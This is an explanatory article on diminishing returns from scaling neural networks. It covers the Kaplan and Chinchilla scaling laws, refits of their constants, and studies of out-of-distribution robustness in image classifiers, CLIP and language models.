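# Diminishing returns from scaling data and parameters: generalisation, robustness and the debate over general intelligence

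## What do scaling laws say, and what counts as diminishing returns?

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. During training, the network makes predictions on example data, and an algorithm measures the error and makes many small adjustments to the parameters to reduce it. In the years after 2020, the main way to improve language models, the networks behind chatbots and coding assistants, was to make them larger and train them on more text. As models and training data grow, the error falls along a smooth curve. The curve is regular enough that researchers can fit a formula, called a scaling law, to small models and use it to estimate how a much larger one will perform. The curve also flattens, so each further gain requires a larger increase in model size and data than the last.

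The flattening does not directly show that progress in AI is slowing, as some commentators conclude, or that larger models will never amount to general intelligence, as others do. General intelligence here means competence across the whole range of intellectual work that people do. Progress can stay fast while returns to data and parameters diminish, because developers can keep raising the inputs or find better methods. Scaling alone, which means adding parameters, data and computation without changing the architecture or training method, might fall short of general intelligence even if the returns were excellent. Predicting familiar text more accurately also may not help a model cope with unfamiliar data, hostile inputs and everyday use.

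### The quantities involved

Language models read and write text in tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. In pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, a model predicts each token in a huge body of text from the ones before it. Its loss, a measure of its prediction error, is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. With natural logarithms, a loss of 1.94 means the model is on average about as uncertain as someone choosing among seven equally likely tokens, since e^1.94 is roughly 7.

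Compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train or run a model. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) count about six operations per parameter for each training token, two to make the prediction and four to work out how to adjust the parameters. Training compute is therefore about 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens.

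The classic scaling laws concern pre-training. They leave out post-training, the later stages that shape a pre-trained model, such as instruction tuning (training on examples of requests and good responses) and reinforcement learning (rewarding successful answers). They also leave out test-time compute, the computation a model uses while answering, for instance to write out long reasoning before its final reply.

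### From Kaplan to Chinchilla

Kaplan and colleagues trained transformers, the architecture behind nearly all language models, with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters. They found that loss followed a power law, a relationship in which multiplying one quantity by a fixed factor always multiplies the other by a fixed factor. With ample data, the loss L of a model with N parameters was L = (N_c/N)^0.076, where N_c is a constant that depends on the vocabulary. Since 2^−0.076 is about 0.95, doubling the parameters reduces the loss by about 5 per cent. The exponents for data and compute were similarly small, at 0.095 and 0.050.

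The paper also recommended how to divide extra compute between model size and training text. For ten times the compute, its formulas gave a model 5.5 times larger, trained on only 1.8 times as much text. Developers broadly followed this advice. OpenAI's GPT-3 (175 billion parameters) and DeepMind's Gopher (280 billion) were each trained on about 300 billion tokens, fewer than two per parameter.

Two years later, *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud et al., 2022) contradicted that advice. Hoffmann's group trained more than 400 models and concluded that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion. Part of the disagreement came from the learning rate, the size of the adjustments made to a model's parameters, which developers lower during a training run. Kaplan's group had used the same schedule for every run, which made short runs look less effective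 than they could have been. To test their own rule, Hoffmann's group trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, using roughly as much compute as Gopher had required. Chinchilla beat Gopher on a wide range of tasks, including by more than seven points on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects.

The formula they fitted, now usually known as the Chinchilla law, is

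L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss of an ideal predictor, which assigns every possible next word its true probability. It is above zero because language is not fully predictable. After "she ordered a cup of", several words are reasonable, and no amount of training can determine which one the writer chose. A/N^α is the penalty for finite size, since a network with N parameters cannot represent the ideal predictor exactly. B/D^β is the penalty for finite training, since the network is trained on only a sample of text, in a single pass. The published values are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. Theory for simpler cases had suggested exponents near one half, at which quadrupling the parameters or tokens would halve the corresponding penalty. With the fitted exponents, halving the size penalty takes nearly eight times the parameters, and halving the data penalty takes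 nearly twelve times the tokens.

Chinchilla is a convenient starting point for applying the formula. Increasing both parameters and training data tenfold takes a hundred times the compute, because compute scales with their product.

| Parameters | Tokens | Compute | Size penalty | Data penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1× | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |
| 700 billion | 14 trillion | 100× | 0.038 | 0.086 | 1.81 |
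| 7 trillion | 140 trillion | 10,000× | 0.017 | 0.045 | 1.75 |

Moving from the top row to the middle row lowers the loss by 0.12. Moving from the middle row to the bottom row takes a hundred times as much compute and lowers the loss by half as much, 0.06. The model's uncertainty in the top row is equivalent to choosing among about 6.9 equally likely tokens. This number falls to 6.1 in the middle row and 5.8 in the bottom row, and its floor is 5.4.

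The single-input laws of 2020 have no such floor. Under them, every doubling of the input reduces the loss by the same percentage, though Kaplan's group did say that the trend must flatten eventually. Under the Chinchilla law, that percentage shrinks as the loss nears E. A run could therefore match the Chinchilla curve exactly and still have a higher loss than someone extrapolating from the 2020 laws would expect.

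### Corrections to the fit

The published constants turned out to be somewhat wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the data points from the colours in a published chart and fitted the formula again. They traced the trouble to two causes. Hoffmann's group had rounded the data exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28, which at 100 billion tokens inflates the data penalty by about 13 per cent. Their fitting program had also stopped too early, and this produced confidence intervals so narrow that they would have needed some 600,000 training runs to justify. A further oddity was that the published constants imply an optimum of about 70 tokens per parameter, whereas Chinchilla had 20. The refit removes the inconsistency:

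L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

With the corrected constants, the predicted losses for the three rows of the table are about 1.97, 1.89 and 1.85. The second step reduces loss by a little under half as much as the first, so the curve still flattens. The estimated floor rises from 1.69 to 1.82 (standard error 0.03). The old constants predict a loss of 1.81 for a hundredfold increase in compute, which would be just below the new floor and so unreachable with any amount of compute.

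Other checks have been more favourable to the original work. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, found that the 2022 paper is ambiguous about its models' sizes, with three possible readings that differ by up to 15.2 per cent. The choice of reading hardly changed the fitted constants, and the optimum stayed near 20 tokens per parameter. When they deliberately distorted the model sizes, the result did change if the error was a fixed amount added to every model's size or a bias that grew with size.

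The fitting method matters too. Another of Hoffmann's procedures, popular with AI companies, trains models of several sizes on the same compute budget, fits a parabola to their losses and takes the lowest point as the best size. The true curve is not a parabola, and Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026) show in *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* that the procedure can miss the optimum even on artificial data without noise. They estimate that this error misallocated 6.5 per cent of the training budget for Meta's largest Llama 3 model, or about $1.4 million.

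A deeper objection is that the Chinchilla law adds the two penalties together, which implies that extra data helps a small model exactly as much as a large one. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Predictable Scale*, trained about 1,000 models and found that the benefit depends on model size. Their law, Farseer, lets both the scale and the exponent of the data penalty vary with model size. On runs outside the fitted range, its average error was 0.50 per cent, against 2.68 per cent for the Chinchilla form. They also found that 20 tokens per parameter is right only at moderate compute budgets, and that the best ratio rises with compute. This is hard to reconcile with the steady ratio that Schaeffer's group recovered from the older data.

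Farseer has not been more accurate than the Chinchilla law in every test. In *Skaling*, Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026) refitted several laws using the same procedure. When they used the full set of training runs from Li's data, Farseer's average error was larger than Chinchilla's within the fitted range (1.73 against 0.77 per cent) and about the same far beyond it. Farseer was clearly more accurate only when the laws were fitted to a sparse selection of low-compute runs. The common procedure may have put Farseer at a disadvantage, because it has more constants to estimate and Li's group had fitted them in stages. Videau's group agree that size and data interact, but they model the interaction by adding a single exponent to the Chinchilla law, applied to the sum of the two penalties. This reduces the law's errors by a factor of 1.5 to 3.

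The general picture is still a smooth curve that flattens. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the 20 to 1 ratio is optimal only for minimising training loss on a fixed training budget, and that developers building products often train a smaller model for much longer because it is cheaper to run afterwards.

### Three meanings of "diminishing returns"

People who say that scaling has hit diminishing returns may mean that the scaling curve flattens, that results are worse than the curve predicts, or that the gains are no longer worth their cost.

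The formula implies diminishing returns, and this has been public knowledge since 2020. In November 2024 the economist Scott Sumner suggested in a blog post that language models faced severe diminishing returns to data. The essayist Gwern replied in the comments under Econlib's *The Importance of Diminishing Returns* that this was true and that everyone in the field already knew it in detail: "The returns have always diminished, right from the start." Returns diminish faster when only one input grows. With the 2022 constants, a model of 70 billion parameters can never get below a loss of about 1.77, however much text it is trained on, because the size penalty stays fixed.

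Gwern uses "diminishing returns" only for results "worse than extrapolation of the known scaling power laws", a definition given in *Scaling ‘Diminishing Returns’*, a short note on Gwern's site. This explains how Gwern's earlier essay *The Scaling Hypothesis* could state that GPT-3 "did not run into diminishing or negative returns". GPT-3's loss was on the predicted curve, even though that curve flattens by definition.

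Showing a shortfall requires a forecast made before the run and a measured loss to compare with it. The open research project Marin has published such a test. *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*, the documentation page for one model in Marin's Delphi series, reports that the team registered a loss forecast for its largest run, based on models trained with 300 times less compute. The largest run had 25 billion parameters and 600 billion tokens, and its final loss came within 0.2 per cent of the forecast. This is good evidence against a shortfall in loss up to about 10^23 operations, but it is little evidence about runs several hundred times larger, such as Llama 3's.

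A scaling forecast also needs an error band, and a realistic one is wide. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) took four published sets of training runs and searched for every version of the Chinchilla formula that matched the data at least as well as the standard fit. When these versions were extrapolated to 300 times the largest run, their estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss differed by factors of 14 to 146. The gap looks smaller when measured in loss, because the curve is so flat. Starting from the middle row of the table, 14 times more compute lowers the loss by only about 2 per cent. A result 2 per cent worse than forecast could therefore reflect either a serious failure of scaling or an ordinary error in the fit.

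Most public reports of a shortfall don't come close to meeting this standard. Sumner's post quoted a Bloomberg story that an OpenAI model known as Orion "didn't hit the company's desired performance". This compares the model with the company's goal rather than with a scaling law's prediction. Gwern listed possible causes of such rumours: a failed training run, a model that learned to predict text less well than it should have, or a smaller increase in compute than the hundredfold increase between earlier generations. The loss might also have been on target while benchmark scores stalled, or the scores might have risen without impressing users. Only some of these would mean that the scaling law had failed.

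Another complaint is about how much compute each improvement takes. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025) calculates from the 2020 results that halving the loss, from 6 to 3, took about a million times the compute. Charts of scaling laws tend to hide this because both axes are logarithmic, so a straight line can represent a very large increase in compute. By the essay's figures, GPT-3 and GPT-4 each used about 70 times the compute of the model before. The essay does not conclude that the spending was foolish, since there was room to increase budgets enormously and a model's value may rise much faster than its loss falls.

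A small drop in loss can accompany a substantial improvement in performance. The 2022 formula gives a loss of 1.99 for Gopher and 1.94 for Chinchilla, a difference of about 0.06 before rounding, and Chinchilla scored seven points higher on MMLU. *Metaphors for What Scaling May Solve*, an essay in the newsletter Interconnects, gives the example of a 1,000-step task in which raising the success rate of each step from 99.9 to 99.99 per cent increases the chance of finishing without an error from 36.8 to 90 per cent.

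Evidence for one of these claims is not evidence for the others. A plot of loss against compute always bends on linear axes, so the bend doesn't show whether a run fell short of its forecast. A company that cancels a larger model as too expensive has judged that it isn't worth the money, but the model might still have performed as the scaling law predicted. A model that clearly misses its forecast may still earn back its cost many times over. A fall in the price of computing hardware can also make a model worth training without changing any constant in the scaling law.

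### Why the law is silent about unfamiliar data, hostile inputs and reliability

If a post office trains a program on one region's mail to read handwritten postcodes, new envelopes from that region are in-distribution, meaning that they come from the same kind of data as the training set. Envelopes from another country, where people write their ones and sevens differently, are out-of-distribution (OOD), meaning that they differ systematically from the training data. Adversarial robustness is resistance to inputs deliberately chosen to cause errors, such as a postcode with two tiny pen strokes added so that the program reads a 3 as an 8. Reliability is how consistently and predictably a system succeeds, as distinct from its average success rate. If two programs each misread one envelope in a hundred, but one fails only on smudged ink and the other fails at random, the first is more reliable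 because clerks know which envelopes to check by hand.

A scaling law fitted to in-distribution loss contains no information about performance on other distributions, adversarial robustness or reliability. The loss is an average over one distribution of text, and all five constants in the Chinchilla formula are specific to that distribution. E, for example, measures the unpredictability of that text. Other data could have a different floor and different exponents, which cannot be worked out from the fit. A low average is also compatible with very bad results on inputs that are rare in the training text, since these barely affect the average. Adversarial robustness depends on such inputs because attackers look for the worst case. Reliability depends partly on whether errors cluster in recognisable places or fall anywhere, which an average cannot show. The law also describes the model before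 post-training, which changes it further.

The link between loss and these other properties might be strong, weak or absent, so it has to be measured. Early results on unfamiliar text were encouraging. Kaplan and colleagues also tested their models on books, Wikipedia and other sources that differed from the training set. Loss on these sources was higher by a roughly constant amount, but it fell in step with loss on the training distribution. More recent results are mixed. *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs* (2025) compares how 255 models improve on different kinds of test material as compute grows from 10^18 to 10^20 operations, a small budget by current standards. It concludes that scale raised performance overall but "is not a universal equalizer". Performance across the academic subjects in MMLU converged towards parity, while the gaps between regional dialects of English shifted with the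 size of the population that speaks them.

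## Does accuracy on unfamiliar data keep rising with scale?

Researchers first measured accuracy on unfamiliar data with image classifiers, networks that assign each photograph to one of a fixed list of classes. Most of these were trained on ImageNet, which has about 1.2 million labelled photographs in 1,000 classes. A classifier's ordinary accuracy is the share of held-out ImageNet photographs that it labels correctly. Later test sets used new pictures of the same classes. For ImageNetV2, researchers repeated the original collection procedure as closely as they could. ObjectNet shows everyday objects at odd angles against random backgrounds, ImageNet-Sketch consists of black-and-white drawings, and ImageNet-R contains paintings, sculptures and other renditions.

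The image classifiers of 2020 were less accurate on ImageNetV2 than on ImageNet, although the two sets of photographs look much alike and people do about equally well on both. More accurate classifiers did better on both sets, so it was hard to tell whether any of them had become more robust or only more accurate in general.

### Separating robustness from accuracy

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) argue in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* that accuracy on shifted data, which differ from the ordinary test set, is by itself a poor measure of robustness. In their example, classifier A labels 80 per cent of ordinary photographs correctly and 75 per cent of shifted ones, while classifier B labels 90 and 76 per cent correctly. B is more accurate on both sets, but its accuracy falls by 14 points and A's by only 5. Taori, Dave and colleagues propose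 effective robustness, the accuracy a model achieves on shifted data beyond what its ordinary accuracy predicts.

To compute it, they take a group of standard models, which have seen only the ImageNet training set and have had no special treatment for robustness. They plot each model's shifted accuracy against its ordinary accuracy, after converting both to log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p). On this scale the points lie close to a straight line. The fitted line supplies a baseline β(x), the shifted accuracy to expect from a standard model with ordinary accuracy x. Effective robustness is the vertical distance from that baseline:

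ρ = shifted accuracy − β(ordinary accuracy)

If, for example, the shift to unfamiliar data halved every model's odds of being right, a model with 80 per cent accuracy on ordinary data (odds of 4 to 1) would have 66.7 per cent accuracy on unfamiliar data (2 to 1). A model with 90 per cent accuracy on ordinary data (9 to 1) would have 81.8 per cent on unfamiliar data (4.5 to 1).

| Model | Ordinary accuracy | Shifted accuracy | Baseline | Effective robustness |
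|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 75% | 66.7% | +8.3 points |
| B | 90% | 76% | 81.8% | −5.8 points |

A is well above the line and B is below it, even though B has the higher shifted accuracy. The invented line is close to the real one that Taori's group fitted for ImageNetV2. For a model with 88.3 per cent ordinary accuracy, the invented line predicts a drop of 9.2 points and the fitted line predicts 8.6.

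By the same arithmetic, a larger model can gain accuracy on shifted data without closing the gap. If enlarging a standard model raises its ordinary accuracy from 80 to 90 per cent, the line predicts that its shifted accuracy will rise from 66.7 to 81.8 per cent. That is a gain of 15 points, compared with 10 on ordinary data. But the model is still 8 points less accurate on shifted data, and its effective robustness remains zero. As long as it stays on the line, the gap disappears only when ordinary accuracy reaches 100 per cent.

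A technique can raise ρ while lowering accuracy on both the standard and the shifted data, so a positive ρ is not enough to make a model useful. Taori and colleagues therefore also report how much each technique changes accuracy on the shifted data. On one test made of neighbouring video frames, models hardened against deliberate attacks had an average ρ of 6.7 points, but the hardened versions of one common network were, on average, 8.5 points less accurate on those frames than the untreated network.

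### Why models stay on the line

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) looked for the same pattern well beyond ImageNet, using more than 3,000 trained models. They fitted lines using the probit, a transformation much like log-odds. The fit had an R² of 0.996 for ImageNetV2, where 1 is a perfect fit, and 0.984 for satellite photographs taken in later years than the training data. Methods from before deep learning, such as nearest neighbours, fell on the same lines as modern networks.

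Their most useful experiments for the debate about scale changed one thing at a time. Using CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, they varied model size, training length and the amount of training data, from 1 to 80 per cent of the full set. Each of these affected the models' accuracy but left the line unchanged.

A simple mathematical model suggests why. Suppose there are two classes, and the examples of each form a round cloud of points in a space of d dimensions. One cloud has its centre at μ, the other at −μ, and both have spread σ. A linear classifier separates them with a flat boundary at right angles to some direction θ, which has length 1. Its accuracy is Φ(θ·μ/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, so accuracy is highest when θ points the same way as μ. Now let the data shift. The centre moves to αμ + βΔ, where Δ is a random direction and β here is simply the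 size of the move, and the spread becomes γσ. The accuracy on the shifted data is

Φ((α θ·μ + β θ·Δ) / γσ)

In a space with many dimensions, two unrelated directions are almost perpendicular. The term θ·Δ is therefore tiny, of the order of 1/√d, and dropping it leaves

Φ⁻¹(shifted accuracy) ≈ (α/γ) × Φ⁻¹(ordinary accuracy)

This is a straight line on the probit scale, and its slope depends only on the shift. With α = 0.7 and γ = 1, a classifier with 90 per cent ordinary accuracy gets 81.5 per cent on the shifted data, and one with 99 per cent gets 94.8. More data of the same kind helps the classifier find a better θ, which raises both accuracies. To rise above the line, the classifier needs a θ that points partly towards Δ, and it can find one reliably only if the training data contain some information about the shift. Real images are far less regular than the model's round clouds, but later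 experiments bear out its prediction that data from new sources can move a classifier off the line while more data from the old source cannot.

Some shifts do not produce a linear relationship between ordinary accuracy and accuracy on the shifted data. Camelyon17 is a set of microscope images of breast tissue whose test images come from a hospital absent from the training data. Among models with 95 per cent ordinary accuracy on it, accuracy at the new hospital ranged from about 50 per cent, no better than chance, to 95 per cent. Averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove the spread. Adding random noise to CIFAR-10 images also gave a poor linear fit, with an R² of 0.44. When Miller and colleagues gave the noise the same statistical structure as the images, R² rose to 0.93, which agrees with their theory.

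Accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar data can even be negatively correlated, so that a model that improves on the first gets worse on the second. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, show that this can happen when the training data is noisy and has many features that are irrelevant to the task. They prove that, for linear classifiers, such conditions force a large error on unfamiliar data. The two accuracies often rise together, but a developer can't assume they will in a new application without checking.

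### More parameters, more images or different images?

When developers scale up a model, the number of parameters, the volume of training data and the data's coverage (the range of subjects, styles and conditions it includes) tend to grow together. Taori and colleagues' collection of 204 classifiers allows some comparisons between these three factors, because thirty of the classifiers were trained on much more data than the standard training set contains.

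To isolate the effect of model size, one set of comparisons used four networks of the same design but increasing width, all trained on the same billion Instagram pictures. Ordinary accuracy rose from 82.7 per cent for the narrowest to 85.4 per cent for the widest. Effective robustness on ImageNetV2 was 1.6, 1.5, 1.5 and 1.3 points, from narrowest to widest. The wider networks were more accurate on the shifted photographs, but by no more than their higher ordinary accuracy would predict.

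Training on more data did not consistently improve robustness. A network trained on 300 million of Google's own images, roughly 300 times the usual amount, had an effective robustness of −0.2 points. Another, trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes instead of 1,000, reached 2.1 points. Five networks trained on an even larger version of ImageNet, with about 21,000 classes, all had slightly negative effective robustness, whatever their size. The most accurate model in the collection had also been trained on Google's images, and its accuracy dropped by 7.5 points on ImageNetV2 instead of the expected 8.6. Taori's group concluded that even a thousand times more data left most of the gap open.

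They also ran a controlled test, cutting the ImageNet training set to as little as one thirty-second of its size, or to 125 of its 1,000 classes. Accuracy fell, but effective robustness did not change. This shows that the amount of data alone doesn't affect effective robustness at or below the size of ImageNet. The group noted that the result doesn't rule out an effect at much larger sizes, once ordinary accuracy has nearly stopped rising.

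On the renditions in ImageNet-R, some models trained with extra data were as much as 29 points above the line, far more than on ImageNetV2. The billion Instagram pictures used to train some of these models probably included many drawings and paintings, in which case ImageNet-R was not very unfamiliar to them.

### CLIP leaves the line

In 2021 OpenAI released CLIP, a model trained on 400 million images from the web and their captions. It learned to match each image with its own caption rather than the captions of other images. To classify a photograph, a user supplies a phrase for each class, such as "a photo of a dog", and CLIP picks the phrase that fits best. Researchers call the resulting accuracy zero-shot because CLIP needs no ImageNet training to do this.

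CLIP was much more robust than earlier models. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) report in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* that a typical ImageNet classifier lost 12 points of accuracy on ImageNetV2, while CLIP lost 6. CLIP differed from earlier classifiers in many ways, and they set out to find which difference mattered. They considered the size of the training set, its distribution, the use of language in training, the use of phrases at test time, and the matching objective.

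To test the role of language, they recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 ImageNet photographs. They then trained one network on these images and their text, using CLIP's method, and another on the same images with ordinary class labels. Both networks fell on roughly the same line, far below CLIP's, so learning from captions had added no robustness when the images were the same.

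The opposite experiment kept CLIP-like images and removed nearly all the language. The group took a network trained on 15 million varied Flickr images without text and fine-tuned it as an ordinary classifier on the 1.7 million of those images whose captions named exactly one ImageNet class. The network scored 35.7 per cent on ImageNet and averaged 18.8 per cent on the shifted sets, compared with 37.9 and 19.9 per cent for CLIP trained on all 15 million images and their captions. The two systems had similar effective robustness, and both were above the ImageNet line.

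Neither testing more than a hundred variations in the test-time phrases nor applying matching objectives to ImageNet alone produced a real gain in robustness. Only changing the source of the images made much difference. Captions still helped indirectly, because they let developers use hundreds of millions of varied images without paying anyone to label them.

The case against sheer volume as the explanation is weaker than the rest. Fang and colleagues ruled it out by citing earlier experiments on subsets of existing training sets. They did not train on, say, 400 million images as narrow as ImageNet's, because nobody has such a collection. Web-scale datasets are both large and varied, and the experiments separate the effects of volume and variety only at smaller sizes.

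### Were the drawings already in the training set?

A varied training set might help CLIP simply by containing pictures much like those in the test. In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) examined LAION-400M, a public collection of captioned web images that researchers use to reproduce CLIP. They found near-duplicates of 3.1 per cent of the ImageNet-Sketch drawings in LAION, against 0.04 per cent in ImageNet's training set. CLIP's accuracy also rose with similarity, from 35 per cent on drawings with no close match in LAION to as much as 69 per cent on those with a duplicate there.

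The group then removed the close matches and trained CLIP again from scratch. For each drawing in the test set, they found the most similar image in ImageNet's training set and deleted every LAION image that resembled the drawing more closely. This removed 8.3 million of about 201 million images and left the test drawings as far from LAION as from ImageNet. Accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch fell from 50.2 to 44.8 per cent. A standard ImageNet classifier with the same ordinary accuracy, 68 per cent, would score about 14 per cent on the drawings, so CLIP kept an advantage of about 30 points. Pruning for six test sets at once, which removed 12.4 million images, gave almost the same result, 44.1 per cent.

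The experiment rules out near-copies as the main explanation, but the training data still contains other drawings. If the test contains a sketch of a dog, the procedure deletes similar dog sketches and keeps sketches of cats and chairs. CLIP might combine what it learned about sketches in general with what it learned about dogs from photographs. Mayilvahanan and colleagues acknowledged this and noted that a stricter test would need a reliable way to remove an entire style.

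*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024), a follow-up, ran that test by sorting LAION images by style and training CLIP on natural images alone, with no drawings, paintings or other renditions. Performance on renditions dropped substantially, and the paper concluded that examples of the right style explain a large part of CLIP's apparent success on unfamiliar images. The two studies are consistent, because CLIP does not need to have seen a similar drawing of the same object but depends heavily on having seen drawings. Separate experiments test whether networks can combine familiar elements in new ways.

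### How many examples does a concept need?

Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) examined how much coverage a model might need in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*. They compiled 4,029 concepts, such as animal species and types of object, from 27 test datasets. For each concept, they counted the image-caption pairs in five web training sets where the caption contained the word and an automatic tagger found the thing in the image. They needed the tagger because captions often leave out what is in the picture or mention things that are not there.

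They compared these counts with the accuracy of CLIP-style models on each concept, and did the same for models that generate images from text. Accuracy rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the count:

accuracy ≈ a + b × log₁₀(number of examples)

Every tenfold increase in examples adds about the same number of points, b. Going from 100 examples to 1,000 helps as much as going from 10,000 to 100,000. The title refers to "exponential data" because steady gains in accuracy require multiplying the data. The pattern held when the group controlled for test images that closely resembled training images, and when they used synthetic data. They also built a test of rare concepts, and models of all kinds did poorly on it.

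The result suggests that collecting more of the web at random is an inefficient way to improve accuracy on rare concepts. Suppose a species of beetle appears in one image-caption pair per million. A collection of 400 million pairs contains about 400 examples. To reach 4,000 by random collection, a developer needs 4 billion pairs, nearly all of which show something else.

But the developer could also find 3,600 more photographs of the beetle without expanding the whole dataset at the same rate, because the log-linear law relates accuracy on a concept to the number of examples of that concept. The law doesn't establish that frequency is the only cause of higher accuracy. Common things may be easier to recognise because, for example, they look more distinctive or have less ambiguous names, and a comparison across existing concepts can't fully separate these explanations. The straight line must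 bend at some point, because accuracy can't exceed 100 per cent. But the study does undermine the idea that a large model routinely recognises things that barely appear in its training data.

### The same pattern in language

Language models have no single equivalent of ImageNet, so researchers often compare losses instead of accuracies. A loss-to-loss law relates a model's loss on one body of text to its loss on another. Its usual form is

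L₂ = K × (L₁ − E₁)^κ + E₂

Here L₁ and L₂ are the two losses, E₁ and E₂ are their floors, and K and κ set the shape of the curve. If K and κ both equal 1, the two losses differ by a fixed amount, which is roughly what Kaplan's group found for books and Wikipedia.

*LLMs on the Line* (2025), by several of the researchers behind the CLIP pruning studies, reports that changing a language model's pre-training data changes this curve, while model size, training settings, architecture and tokenizer (the component that splits text into tokens) have little effect on it. Even transformers and Mamba, an architecture that works on quite different principles, followed nearly the same curve. Much as with image classifiers, a larger model moves further along the curve, and the data determine which curve it is on. The formula also implies that L₂ approaches a limit, E₂, as L₁ approaches its floor. Since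 the constants depend on the training data, a larger model trained on the same text cannot reduce L₂ below E₂.

Researchers have fitted scaling laws directly to performance on unfamiliar data in dense retrieval, a search method. A language model converts queries and documents into lists of numbers, and the system returns the documents whose numbers best match the query's. In *On the Scaling of Robustness and Effectiveness in Dense Retrieval*, Liu, de Rijke and colleagues (2025) trained such models with 0.5 to 87 million parameters on 30,000 to 480,000 pairs of queries and passages. They tested the models on 18 English datasets from other fields and a similar Chinese collection. The loss measured how well a model picked out the right passage from among 256 random ones.

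Loss on the unfamiliar datasets followed a power law with a floor, much like the Chinchilla law. For data volume the fit was very close, with an R² of 0.998 in English and 0.996 in Chinese. Loss did not plateau suddenly within the range tested. Larger models improved search on familiar data more than on unfamiliar data, while Liu and colleagues found that additional training pairs helped more on unfamiliar data. They suggest that more pairs bring more variety, which again points to coverage, although they did not vary volume and variety separately.

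In their joint formula for model size and data, size has only a weak effect on robustness, which is an average of performance on unfamiliar datasets and performance under attack. The exponent for size is 0.10 for robustness and 0.38 for ordinary performance, so doubling the parameters reduces the size-related part of the loss by about 7 and 23 per cent respectively. The exponent for data is also lower for robustness, at 0.78 against 1.10. In this fit, robustness therefore responds less than ordinary performance to both inputs, although it responds more to data than to size.

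Liu's group extrapolate that improving a strong 7-billion-parameter model by 10 per cent on both measures would take about 175 billion parameters and ten times the data. A model that size would be roughly 2,000 times larger than any they used to fit the law, so the estimate is a rough guess at best. They also use "robustness" to mean plain performance on unfamiliar data, without subtracting what ordinary performance would predict. Their curves show that performance on unfamiliar data keeps improving with scale, but not that it exceeds that prediction.

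### Can a different training objective move the line?

A study from December 2025 provides some evidence that the line depends on how a model learns, not only on its data. Ordinary classifiers are discriminative, meaning they learn p(y | x), the probability of a label y given an input x. A generative classifier learns p(x | y), the probability of the input given the label. To classify an image, it estimates how probable the image is under each label, then uses Bayes' rule to choose a label.

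The difference matters because discriminative classifiers tend to pick up shortcuts. CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, contains very few blond men, so a network trained to predict blond hair can get most training examples right by using signs of the person's gender. Its error on those examples is then close to zero, so training on them teaches it little more about hair. A generative classifier has to model the whole image, including the hair.

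In *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025) compared generative and discriminative classifiers on five test sets, training every model from scratch. The generative classifiers had the best accuracy under shift on all five. On Camelyon17, the tissue images, accuracy at the new hospital was 90.8 per cent, against 78.3 for a standard classifier. On CelebA, accuracy on the worst-served group was 69.4 per cent against 50.5, though an existing technique for rebalancing the data reached 68.9. On CivilComments, a set of online comments, worst-group accuracy rose from 53.3 to 61.4 per cent, while ordinary accuracy fell from 90.6 to 79.8. The generative classifiers were clearly above the discriminative line on CelebA and CivilComments, but were further along the same line on satellite images and on Waterbirds, a set of bird pictures with misleading backgrounds.

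Adding parameters did little for the discriminative networks. Tripling the depth of a standard image network, from 50 layers to 152, brought no improvement on Waterbirds or Camelyon17, and on the satellite images only the step from 50 to 101 layers helped. Larger generative classifiers did better on the satellite images and CivilComments, on both familiar and unfamiliar data. But on Camelyon17, a small generative classifier was significantly more accurate at the new hospital than one 5.5 times its size. Li and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, in which a model with too many parameters for its data learns accidental details of the training examples. That explanation is plausible, but a single reversal on Camelyon17 is weak evidence about size, because Miller's group found that models equally accurate on familiar data ranged from chance level to 95 per cent on this test.

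For each image, the generative classifiers in this study run the network on 100 noisy copies for every possible label, which the researchers consider impractical for now. In a simplified mathematical setting, they also found that the discriminative approach does better under some conditions, mainly when the relevant feature is itself unreliable. Still, the results show that the line for standard classifiers is not a fixed limit on what a model can learn from a given training set.

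### Where a plateau would come from

On most of these tests, accuracy on unfamiliar data keeps rising as long as accuracy on familiar data does. If both plateau together, the model has stopped learning from the data it has, and more parameters, more data of the same kind or better training may raise both again. If accuracy on unfamiliar data plateaus while accuracy on familiar data keeps rising, the earlier relationship between the two no longer holds, and more of the same data is unlikely to help.

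Experiments with LAION show that adding more images can matter little once the training set contains the right ones. Mayilvahanan's group ranked LAION's images by their similarity to six common test sets and kept only the most similar 100 million, a quarter of the collection. CLIP trained on that quarter performed about as well on those tests as CLIP trained on twice as many images. When the group instead deleted the most similar images, accuracy fell much faster than when it deleted the same number at random. The selection relied on knowing the tests in advance, but developers cannot know in advance what situations a deployed system will meet. A huge, indiscriminate collection is therefore a sensible way for them to obtain coverage, even if most of it turns out to be unnecessary for any one purpose.

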